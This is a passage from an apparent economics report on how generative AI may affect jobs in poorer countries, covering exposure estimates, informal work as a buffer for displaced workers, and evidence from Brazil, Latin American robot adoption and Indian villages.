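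Many of the surveys asked about internet access at home rather than at work. A clerk with no connection at home may well have one at the office, so the buffer is probably even smaller than estimated. Workers can also lose jobs to AI without being online themselves, because the employer or a foreign client is the one adopting it.

### The same job title, different work

Applying an index built on Polish tasks to other countries means assuming that an accounts clerk in Vientiane does the same work as one in Warsaw. To test this, Gmyrek and colleagues used OECD and World Bank skills surveys in which people in 46 countries reported what they do at work. Even in occupations rated highly exposed on the index, workers in poorer countries did much less analysis and problem-solving, which is the work generative AI is best suited to, and more routine and physical work, such as handling paper documents.

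When the researchers re-estimated exposure from these answers, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking and Japan and Singapore rose. Standard indices therefore probably overstate exposure in poorer countries, so the 15 per cent figure for low-income countries is probably too high.

The size of the correction is less certain. The World Bank surveys covered only towns and dated from 2012 to 2016, and on average 38 per cent of respondents did not answer the questions about reading at work. Gmyrek and colleagues replaced the weak answers with predictions based on computer use, which nearly everyone had reported. Much of the adjustment therefore reflects computer use about a decade ago, and later surveys show that it has grown. Clerks who carry paper files are also protected only until their offices go digital.

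### Why the published figures differ

According to the World Bank, generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. These figures come from the same index as the 15 and 32 per cent above, but they include only the jobs AI is more likely to automate, which correspond to gradients 3 and 4. The World Bank separately counts the jobs AI is more likely to assist, which make up 16.2 per cent in low- and middle-income countries and, according to its announcement of the report (World Bank 2026), 18.7 per cent in high-income ones. Together the two groups make up 32.9 per cent of jobs in high-income countries, close to the figure that Gmyrek and colleagues give, and 20.7 per cent in low- and middle-income countries. The 20.7 per cent is higher than the 15 per cent for low-income countries alone because middle-income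 countries have more office work.

The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) uses the narrowest definition of high exposure, gradient 4 alone. By that definition, 3.3 per cent of Southeast Asian employment, or 11.7 million workers, is highly exposed, out of 22.9 per cent with some exposure. Adding gradient 3 raises the highly exposed share to 5.5 per cent, not far from the World Bank's 4.5 per cent.

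| Source | Countries | What it counts | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues | High-income | Gradients 1 to 4 | About 32% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Low-income | Gradients 1 to 4 | About 15% |
| World Bank | High-income | Gradients 3 and 4 | 14.2% |
| World Bank | Low- and middle-income | Gradients 3 and 4 | 4.5% |
| ILO | Southeast Asia | Gradients 1 to 4 | 22.9% |
| ILO | Southeast Asia | Gradient 4 | 3.3% |

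Some studies find that a higher share of jobs is exposed to AI because they use a lower cutoff. Gradients 1 to 4 of the ILO–NASK index cover about a quarter of all occupations, while a 2024 study for the International Monetary Fund by Cazzaniga and others counted every occupation above the median, or half of them, as exposed. The World Bank gets similar results when it applies the median cutoff to the ILO–NASK index.

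*Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) estimates AI exposure in Latin America and predates the 2025 index. According to eTrade for all's *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America*, the paper estimates that 26 to 38 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI, with 8 to 14 per cent likely to become more productive and 2 to 5 per cent at risk of full automation. Many exposed jobs fall into neither group. The ILO's older method had a residual category known as the "big unknown", which the gradients were meant partly to clear up.

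News reports often quote the largest exposure figure and describe it as the number of jobs at risk. When the ILO estimated early in 2026 that 27.2 per cent of Filipino workers, about 12.7 million people, were in exposed jobs, BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) described this as the highest level of jobs at risk in the region. Only about 4 per cent of Filipino workers are in gradient 4, the ILO's highest exposure category, and the ILO's July estimates put Singapore's overall exposure higher, at 42.2 per cent. In Viet Nam, about 11.5 million people are in exposed jobs, but only about a million, less than 2 per cent of the workforce, do work that is both highly exposed and standardised enough to automate, according to Việt Nam News' *GenAI could transform millions of jobs in Việt Nam*.

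### A small effect on national unemployment

Because so few jobs are at risk, AI can add little to national unemployment in these countries, even if surveys classify everyone correctly. Two hypothetical countries each have a labour force of 10 million and an unemployment rate of 5 per cent. One has the World Bank's share of automatable jobs for low- and middle-income countries, and the other has its share for high-income countries. AI then eliminates one in five of the automatable jobs in each country, a proportion chosen only for illustration.

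| | 4.5% of jobs at risk | 14.2% of jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk | 427,500 | 1,349,000 |
| Jobs lost | 85,500 | 269,800 |
| Unemployment rate if everyone who loses a job searches full time | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Unemployment rate if one third search and the rest take informal work | 5.3% | 5.9% |

If everyone who is displaced looks for work, the unemployment rate rises by 2.7 points in the second country and by only 0.9 in the first. Informal work hides 0.6 points of the first country's rise, leaving 0.3. Most of the gap between the two countries therefore comes from the first having fewer jobs at risk, and in that respect the unemployment rate would be accurate.

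The share of jobs at risk could grow. In one World Bank scenario, AI also becomes able to do routine manual work, and more than half of employment in low- and middle-income countries is exposed by 2035. In a more moderate scenario, 25 per cent is exposed.

### Who holds the jobs at risk

National averages also hide how much more these jobs matter to women and young people. In Southeast Asia, 4.8 per cent of women work in gradient 4 occupations, compared with 2.3 per cent of men. The gap is widest in Thailand and the Philippines, where women are three to four times as likely as men to hold such jobs. Young people are slightly overrepresented. In the Philippines, 4.6 per cent of workers aged 15 to 24 are in gradient 4, against 3.9 per cent of older workers.

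Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler reach similar conclusions from survey records of nearly 1.4 million people. Among people of similar age, education and industry, the odds of being in an automatable job rather than a little-exposed one were more than twice as high for women as for men, and about a quarter higher in towns than in the countryside. Education made a far larger difference than either. The earlier Latin American study also found that the risk of automation was concentrated among women and among urban, young, educated and formal workers.

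The jobs at risk also tend to pay better than the alternatives, though this varies. According to the ILO, employees in gradient 3 earned the most per hour in a set of Southeast Asian countries, and clearly more than unexposed workers in Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Viet Nam. Clerks are less well off than programmers. In the 16 countries of Latin America and West Africa for which Gmyrek and colleagues had data on household income or spending, many occupations in gradients 3 and 4 were near the national median and some were well above it. The exposed occupations below the median were all in gradient 1. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households are exposed, against 6 per cent in the poorest fifth.

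In low-income countries, only about a tenth of workers have formal jobs. If 3 per cent of all workers are in gradients 3 and 4, the upper limit of the estimate, and two thirds of them are formal, then about a fifth of formal jobs are at risk. If all of those jobs disappeared, only 2 per cent of workers would lose their jobs, but it would badly hurt the prospects of people hoping for work with a contract and a pension.

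Since most of these workers are educated, some of their losses may show up in the headline rate after all.

### Office jobs that never appear

In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many women their first paid job and young people a way into better jobs. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that poor countries may skip this stage, because AI will do the office work before they have created many office jobs. They call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory employment stops growing while a country is still poor.

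This kind of displacement would be especially hard to detect. A young woman who would have become a bank clerk in 2035 sells clothes at a market instead, and she has no earlier office wage to compare her earnings with. Researchers could only compare her country's office employment with the level they would expect given its income and education, and such comparisons are open to dispute.

In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019, before generative AI arrived, according to the World Bank. So far, Southeast Asia does not appear to be bypassing jobs exposed to AI. Employment in exposed occupations there rose from 66 million in 2017 to 74 million in 2022 and 80 million in 2025, although growth in the most exposed group, gradient 4, slowed after 2022 and young people's employment in exposed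 jobs fell in the Philippines and Thailand. The ILO found no evidence of large-scale job losses. Employment might still have grown more without AI, and clerical employers may not have adopted it yet. In one week of February 2026, office support made up a fairly small share of the region's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, even though clerks rank highest for exposure.

### The case for optimism

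The World Bank expects AI to assist 16.2 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and automate 4.5 per cent. Its economists say the 16.2 per cent figure may be too low because it leaves out new tasks that AI might make possible. Nearly 90 per cent of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten people. Few of these businesses can afford an accountant or a marketing adviser, and a chatbot on a phone could do some of that work. On average across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, about a fifth of formal firms with 5 to 19 employees already use a chatbot.

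It is less clear whether the help reaches the people who need it most. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, but those who had been struggling did worse, partly because they were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business. Adoption is also still low in poorer countries. By April 2025, 4.7 per cent of internet users in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25 per cent in high-income countries. The 16.2 per cent figure also does not account for missing internet connections or differences in what people do at work, both of which reduce the likely gains.

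The headline unemployment rate would miss much of this benefit too. If an AI tool helps a trader manage her stock and her profits rise by a third, she is employed both before and after. Judging whether AI has helped or harmed workers like her requires data on their earnings.

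## How informal work absorbs people who lose formal jobs

When a bank closes its back office, some of the clerks may open food stalls, drive motorcycle taxis or keep the books of small shops for cash. Economists call informal work a buffer when it takes in people who lose formal jobs or can't find them. If the buffer works perfectly, formal employment shrinks and the unemployment rate doesn't change. Studies of earlier shocks in Latin America suggest that the buffer does work, but can take years and serves some workers much better than others.

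### A model of cheaper AI

Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, built a mathematical model of a Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. Formal firms in the model use machinery and buildings, formal workers, and AI that they import. Informal businesses sell only at home and use nothing but labour. Their output is

Y = A × L^0.65

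where L is the amount of informal work and A is productivity. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before. Ten more food stalls on a street that already has ten will not double the number of lunches sold there.

People move freely between formal and informal work, so an extra hour has to pay the same in both. If W is the wage and p is the price of informal goods, then

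W = p × 0.65 × A × L^(−0.35)

When formal firms need fewer workers, people move into informal work, and the extra labour pushes down what an hour there earns.

Formal firms combine AI (M) and formal labour (F) into a bundle, Z, which they then use together with machinery and buildings:

Z = [θM^ρ + (1 − θ)F^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ, set at 0.1, is the weight of AI in the bundle. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap workers for AI. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use σ per cent more AI per worker. The table shows the effect of halving the price of AI, with wages unchanged, on a firm that used to spend 10 on AI for every 90 on wages.

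| Elasticity (σ) | AI used per worker | Spending on AI for every 90 spent on wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | 14.1 |
| 1 | Twice as much | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 times as much | 8.7 |

When the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, AI takes a growing share of what firms spend on the two, and Montes-Rojas and colleagues call AI and workers substitutes. When it is below 1, the share going to wages grows, and they call them complements. A chatbot that closes customer complaints without help is probably closer to a substitute, while software that needs an accountant to run it is closer to a complement.

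A growing share for AI does not necessarily reduce employment, because cheaper production also lets a firm sell more and hire more. The result depends on whether this hiring outweighs the jobs lost to AI. Nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution (σ) for AI in Latin America, so the model uses 1.5 where AI substitutes for workers and 0.8 where it complements them, based on indirect evidence from studies of which jobs AI could affect.

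### A worked example

If two formal jobs disappear in an economy with 100 workers, half of them informal, and both people move into informal work, the informal workforce grows from 50 to 52, or by 4 per cent. Informal output rises by a factor of 1.04^0.65 = 1.026, so output per informal worker falls to 1.026 / 1.04 = 0.986 of what it was. At constant prices, informal earnings per worker fall by about 1.4 per cent.

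The unemployment rate does not change, because all 100 people still have work. The economy has lost 4 per cent of its formal jobs, and the only signs are a slightly larger informal share of employment and slightly lower earnings among people who had no connection to the bank or the call centre.

The result is not very sensitive to the exponent. Earnings fall by 1.7 per cent if it is 0.55 instead of 0.65, and by 1.0 per cent if it is 0.75. The assumption of constant prices matters more, because the two newcomers need customers. Households in the model spend a nearly fixed share of their budget on informal goods. If they consume no more formal goods than before, the price of informal goods has to fall by about 2.6 per cent for people to buy the extra output. Informal earnings then fall by about 4 per cent, since much the same spending is spread over 4 per cent more people. For informal earnings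 to hold steady, households would have to consume about 4 per cent more formal goods, so how well informal work cushions job losses depends on whether the rest of the economy is growing.

### What the simulations show

Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulated a 1 per cent fall in the world price of AI. The price then gradually recovers, with about an eighth of the fall remaining after five years. The table shows the changes summed over those 20 quarters, as percentages of the starting level.

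| | Substitutes (σ = 1.5) | Complements (σ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Informal employment | +0.05 to +0.06 | +0.11 to +0.13 |
| Real wage | +0.45 | +1.66 to +1.67 |

These effects on jobs are tiny. In a country with 10 million formal workers, the loss in the first row comes to about 50 jobs in an average quarter. A realistic fall in AI's price would be much larger and would not fade, so the direction of each effect is more informative than its size.

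In the model, informal employment grows whether AI replaces formal workers or helps them. It grows about twice as much when AI helps them, because higher incomes create more demand for services like haircuts and cooked meals, and people work longer hours to supply them. A rise in informal work alone is therefore weak evidence of displacement. Formal employment, however, falls only when AI replaces formal workers.

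Even when AI substitutes for workers, formal employment falls only slightly. Cheaper AI also makes firms expand and invest, so formal employment falls only when the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers exceeds about 1.35. If households switch easily between formal and informal goods, this threshold rises to about 1.88. If they consume the two in fairly fixed proportions, they want many more informal services as they get richer, wages rise sharply, and formal firms cut jobs even when AI complements their workers.

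### Why the average wage can rise when formal jobs disappear

In the simulation, wages rise even though AI replaces workers. Cheaper AI lowers formal firms' costs, so they produce more and households have more to spend. Some of that money goes to informal sellers and raises their prices. The country also pays less for its AI imports and borrows less abroad, which lowers interest rates. Firms then invest more, so each remaining worker has more equipment.

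A simpler reason also follows from the model's long-run equations. Formal firms compete until none makes an excess profit, and the cost of capital eventually returns to its old level. If AI gets cheaper, firms bid for workers until higher wages have used up the saving, whatever the elasticity. The rise in the average wage is thus close to an assumption of the model, and it could fail where a few large employers set wages or where foreign AI suppliers raise their prices once firms depend on them.

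Unemployment cannot rise in the model either, because its single household only divides its hours between formal and informal work. The household also pools all its income, so the model leaves out both the time people spend looking for jobs and the way some lose income while others gain it. The model can show how informal work would act as a buffer, but it is not evidence that displaced people find informal work quickly.

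Equal pay is the least realistic assumption. In 2004, formal employees in Argentina earned an average of $941 a month in inflation-adjusted dollars, while informal employees earned $482, according to household surveys compiled in *The impact of Robots in Latin America* (Brambilla, César and colleagues, 2023). The averages were $651 and $322 in Brazil, and $871 and $516 in Mexico.

With Argentina's averages, the two people in the worked example who lose formal jobs see their pay drop by half, from $941 to about $475, and average earnings across all 100 workers fall by 1.8 per cent. This probably exaggerates the personal loss, since formal workers tend to be better educated and might earn more than the average informal worker after they move. Still, most of the loss falls on two people, and the average wage would barely change.

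Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn that a model with a single household cannot show who gains and who loses. Their welfare accounting deserves particular caution because it shows income from informal work falling when AI complements workers, even though informal hours and the wage both rise in the same simulation.

In the model, informal work can also fail to absorb people who lose formal jobs. In another simulation, firms shift towards AI even though its price has not fallen, for instance because managers have decided to reorganise around it. Formal employment, informal employment and wages all fall, whether AI substitutes for workers or complements them. Households have less to spend, informal sellers lose customers, and people work fewer hours in total. In a real economy, some of those people would be out of work and looking for it.

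### Brazil after the tariff cuts

The best evidence on how quickly informal work absorbs people who lose formal jobs comes from Brazil, which abruptly opened its economy to trade in the early 1990s. Between 1990 and 1995 the average import tariff fell from 30.5 to 12.8 per cent. Farming lost almost no protection, while tariffs on clothing and rubber products fell by more than 30 percentage points. Labour demand fell much more in regions that specialised in the industries with the largest tariff cuts.

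Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, used regional differences in tariff cuts as a kind of natural experiment. They calculated each region's average tariff cut, weighted by the industries that employed its workers, and compared regions whose cuts differed by 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between a hard-hit region and one that was barely touched.

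The study used government records to follow 585,078 people aged 25 to 44 who had formal jobs in industries open to trade in December 1989. By 2010, workers who started in a hard-hit region had spent 9.9 fewer months in formal employment than similar workers elsewhere. The average for the whole group was 125 months. They had also lost formal earnings worth 1.8 years of their old pay. The gap widened for 15 years after the tariff cuts ended, and the workers were no more likely than others to take formal jobs in another region.

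The records contain only formal jobs, so the researchers turned to the census to find out what people did instead.

| Hard-hit regions compared with lightly hit ones, change since 1991 | By 2000 | By 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people without work | Up 3.0 points | No clear difference |
| Share of working-age people in informal work | Up, by somewhat less | Up 5.3 points |
| Earnings of informal workers | Down 4.3% | No clear difference |

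In 2000, years after the last major tariff cut, many people in the hard-hit regions still had no work. By 2010 this employment gap had closed, entirely because informal work, mostly self-employment, had grown. The census does not follow individuals, so it cannot prove that the people without work in 2000 were the ones working informally in 2010. But Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found the same pattern among people born in the same years, which makes this the most likely explanation.

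This is much slower than the instant move in the model. Looking only at the share of people with jobs would have revealed the damage in 2000 but missed it in 2010. It is harder to say whether the headline unemployment rate would have shown it in 2000, because the researchers grouped unemployed people with those outside the labour force.

Informal earnings did not stay down, which is puzzling if many newcomers were competing for the same customers. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak suggest that poorer households switched to cheaper goods from informal sellers, but they had no consumption data to test this. Formal earnings in the same regions continued to fall behind.

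All these figures compare regions with each other, so they do not show how many jobs, if any, Brazil as a whole lost to foreign competition.

### Where labour inspectors rarely come

Informal work can act as a buffer only if employers are willing to hire off the books, and some governments make that difficult. *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade* (Ponczek and Ulyssea, 2021) studies the same tariff cuts between 1991 and 2000, but separates regions by how strictly the state enforced labour law. Its main measure of enforcement is driving distance to labour offices that existed before the cuts, because Brazilian inspectors travel by car and are less likely to visit firms far from an office. A second exercise, which covers only low-skill workers here, measures enforcement by the number of inspections and uses distance to account for the possibility that inspectors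 may go where there are more problems.

| Effect of a large tariff cut | Rise in informality | Rise in share of people without work |
|---|---|---|
| Far from a labour office | 10 points | Almost none |
| Close to a labour office | 3 points | 3.9 points |
| Low-skill workers, 0.9 inspections per 100 firms | 12.1 points | None |
| Low-skill workers, 17.2 inspections per 100 firms | None | 10.3 points |

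The same shock pushed workers into informal jobs in one place and out of work in another. Weak enforcement also allowed more formal firms to survive, probably because some of them kept staff without registering them. Part of the buffer may therefore be inside formal companies, where a worker may keep the same job and lose only the signed work card that entitles her to severance pay and unemployment insurance. The model omits this possibility because it treats formal and informal businesses as separate.

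Regions far from a labour office differ from others in many ways, and remoteness could explain some of the result. The pattern remained when Ponczek and Ulyssea controlled for distance to the state capital, earlier levels of informality, inequality and local government spending. Wage losses also appeared larger where enforcement was weak, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm this.

This implies that countries with similar losses of office jobs to AI could report very different unemployment rates. Where inspectors are active, more of the people who lose these jobs should end up without work.

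### Robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico

Tariffs differ from automation, and the closest test of automation in the region is Brambilla and colleagues' study of industrial robots from 2004 to 2016. Over that period, the number of robots rose from 2,500 to about 20,000 in Mexico, from 200 to just over 10,000 in Brazil, and from almost none to 2,000 in Argentina. The researchers had no count of robots by district, so they estimated it from each district's mix of industries. Booming firms may buy robots and hire workers at the same time, which would hide any job losses. To address this, the researchers used only the part of robot adoption that they could predict from robot adoption in the same industries in 22 European countries.

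In an average year, the number of robots per thousand workers rose by 0.027. An increase of that size raised a district's unemployment rate by 0.10 percentage points relative to less affected districts, and the share of employees who worked informally by 0.23 points. Formal jobs fell by about 0.7 per cent. Informal jobs and self-employment seemed to increase, but the estimates were too imprecise to be sure.

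Robots therefore raised both informality and unemployment. On this evidence, informal work absorbed only some of the people who lost formal jobs, so the headline unemployment rate reflected part of the displacement.

The estimated effect is suspiciously large. It implies about 38 additional unemployed people for each robot, so one more robot per thousand Latin American workers would raise unemployment by 3.8 points. In the United States, the same increase lowered the employed share of the population by only about 0.2 points, according to a study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite. Brambilla and colleagues urge caution and suggest that their measure may also pick up software, outsourcing and other changes that come with robots. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the results for unemployment and informality held up under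 a stricter statistical test, although the result for formal jobs did not.

Unemployment and informality rose most among young workers and showed no clear rise among those over 50, although pay fell sharply for older employees in informal jobs. Robots raised unemployment among people who had not finished secondary school and made informal work more likely for those who had. University graduates were largely unaffected, as might be expected when robots do manual tasks such as welding and packing.

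As in the Brazilian studies, the results are relative. Most districts in the sample improved over these years, so more robots may have meant smaller gains rather than losses.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The tariff cuts and robots in these studies most directly affected industries that make goods, whereas the jobs AI puts most at risk in poorer countries belong mainly to educated city dwellers, many of them women, who work in offices. Ponczek and Ulyssea found that informality cushioned the tariff shock only for low-skill workers. High-skill workers did not move into informal jobs, and the effects on their employment and wages were much smaller. Taken at face value, this weakens the idea that informal work will hide AI displacement, since the people most likely to lose jobs would be those who turn to informal work least.

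But the evidence on education conflicts. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak looked at the same tariff cuts and found that the shifts out of work and into informal work were similar across education levels. Their methods differed from those of Ponczek and Ulyssea, who calculated separate tariff shocks for high-skill and low-skill workers and ended their analysis in 2000. Few of the better-educated workers in either study were graduates with office careers. Nobody has yet shown what large numbers of displaced accountants or customer-service agents do in a mostly informal economy. Some may wait for a better job, which would make them officially unemployed.

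AI also differs from import competition as a shock. Cheaper imports reduced demand for what Brazilian factories made, so the regions that lost jobs also lost income, and informal sellers there lost some of their customers. AI can reduce a firm's need for workers while its sales grow. If the savings stay in the country as higher wages, lower prices or more investment, displaced clerks may find more customers than displaced Brazilian factory workers did. If the savings go to shareholders abroad, the Brazilian case is the better guide. It is probably also the better guide for export call centres, where a cancelled foreign contract removes jobs and brings the local economy no offsetting gain.

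The Brazilian evidence also suggests that losses will spread beyond the workers whom AI replaces. In hard-hit regions, people in services such as shops, which did not compete with imports, also spent 5.7 fewer months in formal work over two decades, partly because they could no longer move into factory jobs. AI could similarly hurt a shop assistant who had hoped to become a bank clerk but has never worked in an exposed job.

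Finally, tariff cuts were a single event, while AI keeps improving. A worker who leaves copywriting for informal translation may find that AI can do that too. In Brazil, people could still sell food or repair shoes long after the factories cut staff. The studies offer little evidence about a shock that keeps reaching new kinds of work, including some of the fallback jobs.

### Do people choose informal work?

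Many economists have evidence against the view, assumed so far, that informal work is a fallback. *Dominant schools of thought* (2019), from WIEGO, a research and advocacy network that supports informal workers, distinguishes several traditions. The oldest, from an ILO mission to Kenya in 1972, treats informal work as a separate, small-scale economy that is easy to enter. Hernando de Soto, a Peruvian economist, argued in 1989 that cumbersome registration rules kept entrepreneurs outside the law. The economist William Maloney argued that many entrepreneurs choose to stay informal because it benefits them, and that red tape is not the main reason.

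*Informality Revisited* (Maloney, 2004) uses economic, sociological and anthropological research from Latin America to argue that the informal sector is primarily an unregulated sector of very small businesses, rather than a pool of people shut out of the formal economy. On this view, a mechanic who leaves a garage to open his own may prefer to be his own boss, even without a pension. A review in IZA World of Labor, an online digest of labour research, accepts that restrictions exclude some people from formal jobs, but notes that many studies find formal and informal labour markets well integrated, which implies that much informal work is voluntary.

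The model of cheaper AI is closer to Maloney's view than to the idea of disguised unemployment. If people can move freely between formal and informal work and earn the same in either, nobody is trapped. The idea of disguised unemployment assumes instead that outsiders are shut out of good jobs. If Maloney is right about a country, a rise in informal work there need not mean that people are worse off.

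Those who see informal work as a choice and those who see it as a last resort are probably describing different people. Someone who has run a repair shop for 15 years may well have chosen it, while someone who lost a formal job last month and now sells phone credit probably did not, even if the survey counts both as self-employed. In Brazil's hard-hit regions, joblessness rose first and self-employment followed. Workers who preferred to work for themselves would have had no reason to wait until the shock was over. Some may have held out for a formal job until their savings or benefits ran out. That looks more like last resort than choice, although informal earnings recovered, which shows that the work was not always as bad as "last resort" suggests.

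Dix-Carneiro, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Trade and Informality in the Presence of Labor Market Frictions and Regulations*, similarly concluded from a model of the whole Brazilian economy that in a downturn the informal sector is an "unemployment buffer" but not a "welfare buffer". It keeps people in work without protecting their standard of living.

The unemployment rate counts street sellers as employed whether or not they chose the work, but that choice matters for judging what the rate misses. One useful test is to ask people who recently moved from formal to informal work whether they would go back at their old pay, which researchers could do in surveys that follow the same people over time.

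### South Africa, where the buffer is small

South Africa's official unemployment rate stayed above 30 per cent from 2021 to 2025. Only about a fifth of workers are in the informal sector, and even by a broader measure, informal employment is far below the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The country has millions of unemployed people but relatively few street traders and workshops, so poverty alone does not force people to take any work they can find.

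Apartheid is part of the explanation, because for decades the government restricted where black South Africans could live and trade. This kept many of them far from customers and prevented businesses from growing over generations. Economists also point to remaining obstacles, such as long and costly journeys into town, crime, a lack of credit, and competition from large supermarket chains. State pensions and child grants support some households without a wage earner, so a few jobless adults can get by on a relative's income. How much each factor contributes is still disputed.

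The earlier example shows why the size of the informal sector matters. When half of all workers are informal, informal work has to grow by 4 per cent to absorb a loss of formal jobs equal to 2 per cent of employment, and informal earnings fall by 1.4 per cent at constant prices. When only a fifth are informal, informal work has to grow by 10 per cent, and with the same exponent earnings fall by 3.3 per cent. If informal work absorbed none of the losses and everyone who lost a job kept looking for another, an unemployment rate of 33 per cent would rise to about 34.3 per cent.

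AI displacement should therefore be easier to see in South Africa's headline unemployment rate than in Ghana's or Bolivia's, at least while people who lose their jobs keep looking for work.

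## Fewer hours and lower pay for people who still count as employed

South Africa's high unemployment is unusual. In most low- and middle-income countries, many people who lose good jobs move into informal work, and the loss appears in their earnings. Weekly earnings can fall while the number of people at work stays the same, because people may work fewer hours than they want or earn less per hour. This report uses "wage compression" to mean a fall in pay per hour or per task for people who keep their jobs, although economists often use the phrase for a narrowing of pay gaps.

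A hypothetical freelance translator works 40 hours a week at $5 an hour. Any of three changes in her market could cut her weekly earnings from $200 to $120.

| What changes | Hours | Pay per hour | Weekly earnings | Status in a labour force survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40 | $5 | $200 | Employed |
| Fewer orders | 24 | $5 | $120 | Employed, perhaps time-related underemployed |
| Lower rates | 40 | $3 | $120 | Employed |
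| Much lower rates and longer days | 60 | $2 | $120 | Employed |

The translator counts as employed throughout. She enters LU2, the rate that counts people short of hours along with the unemployed, only if she is short of orders and tells the interviewer that she wants more hours and could work them. In the last row she works longer than before, so someone looking at working-time figures might think that demand for translators had risen.

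Countries choose the threshold below which they count someone as short of hours. The 2013 International Conference of Labour Statisticians let them base it on the line between part-time and full-time work, on the median or most common working week, or on legal norms, and told them to count the hours a person works across all jobs. A translator who works 60 hours a week would not count as short of hours under any sensible threshold.

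In *Unemployment and Underemployment in Indonesia, 1976-2000*, Dhanani (2004) examined 25 years of labour force data and concluded that most people who worked short hours did so by choice. He thought the government should worry instead about the many adults who had to work extremely long hours to earn a living wage. He also warned that unemployment can be low or falling because employers want more workers, but also because people have left the labour force or slipped into disguised unemployment.

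His finding about short hours depends on what people told interviewers, and an experiment in India gives some reason to distrust such answers.

### Hidden joblessness in Indian villages

Casual labourers in the villages of Odisha, in eastern India, find work a few days at a time. A farmer who needs his paddy fields weeded hires them at their homes, typically for one to three days. Between jobs, many of the men farm a small plot, sell vegetables or collect firewood. *Labor Rationing* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2021) reports that 89 per cent of surveyed men who had signed up for temporary factory work had some kind of household business. They had worked for a wage on about 18 per cent of recent days, and said they would like to on about 60 per cent.

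The men may have preferred running their own businesses to taking jobs at the going wage, or there may have been too few jobs. Breza and colleagues tested which was true by taking some men out of the competition for jobs and observing what the rest did.

Between 2014 and 2018, researchers ran an experiment in 60 villages, arranged in matched pairs. In one village of each pair, they hired an average of 24 per cent of the male casual labour force for two to four weeks of factory work within commuting distance, choosing at random among the men who had signed up. In the other village, they hired between one and five men. The jobs were indoors and paid at least the usual daily wage, so they attracted good workers as well as weak ones.

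Breza and colleagues explain the logic with a village where ten men want work at the going wage but there are only five jobs, so half of them work. If an outside employer hires four of the ten, six men are left for the five jobs. Men who had no work fill the vacancies at the same wage, and five out of six are now working. If they had been idle by choice, farmers would have to offer more money or do without the workers.

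The results depended on the season. The researchers classed months with below-median employment as lean and the others as semi-peak. They left out August and December, the busiest months for planting and harvesting, to avoid disrupting farm work.

| Effect of hiring away about a quarter of the men | Lean months | Semi-peak months |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage in the village | No detectable change | Up 5.0% |
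| Total wage work in the village | No detectable change | Down 22% |
| Wage work among men who signed up but were not hired | Up 38% | No detectable change |
| Self-employment among the same men | Down 24% | Too imprecise to tell |

When a quarter of the men left for factory work in lean months, farmers did not have to pay more or hire less. The men who stayed took the vacant jobs, and their wage work rose from 14.5 per cent of days to about 20 per cent. At least a quarter of the male labour supply had therefore been unable to find work at the going wage. In busier months, each day of factory work reduced wage work in the village by 0.28 days, which is consistent with there being few spare workers.

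The men who filled the vacant places mostly took time from their own businesses and farms, and the drop in their self-employment was about 62 per cent as large as the rise in wage work. Breza and colleagues conclude that at least 24 per cent of lean-season self-employment in this group existed only because the men could not find wage jobs. Among small farmers in the village as a whole, the share was 64 per cent. The 24 per cent figure is less certain than the rest, since a drop that large would occur by chance about one time in eleven if there were no real effect. Data from only the past seven days, which people remember better, show a drop of 31 per cent, and that result is much more certain.

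The lean-season effects disappeared once the factory jobs ended, so it is unlikely that the men's factory wages created the extra work by raising spending in the village.

### What the men told interviewers

Ordinary survey questions would have missed the change. In lean months, the share of days on which men did any work barely moved, because they had swapped one kind of work for another. Interviewers also offered the standard answer for involuntary unemployment, that a man would have liked to work that day but could not find any. He can choose it only if he reports no other work that day, so a man who sold firewood because nobody had hired him does not qualify. The hiring had no detectable effect on how often men gave this answer.

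Breza and colleagues therefore also asked each man, for every day he did no wage work, whether he would have accepted a job at the going wage, regardless of what he did that day. In lean months, the share of days on which men said yes fell by 7.0 percentage points, close to the 5.4-point rise in wage work.

Their question also has a weakness. In lean months, men in the comparison villages said yes for 58 per cent of days and had wage work on another 14.5 per cent. The total of 72.5 per cent is well above the 60 per cent of days on which they had said they wanted such work. Some probably said yes because turning down a job sounds lazy, or because they could have moved their own work to another day. The change in the answers therefore seems more reliable than their level.

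Men in the comparison villages, answering the standard question for each day, said they could not find work on 48 per cent of lean-season days. A weekly unemployment rate would miss much of this, because the one-hour rule counts a man who weeded a field on Tuesday as employed for the whole week.

The experiment covered only men, in one Indian state, in a type of work that AI hardly affects. It is still the clearest evidence that a large part of self-employment can be disguised unemployment, because it is based on what people did when jobs became available.

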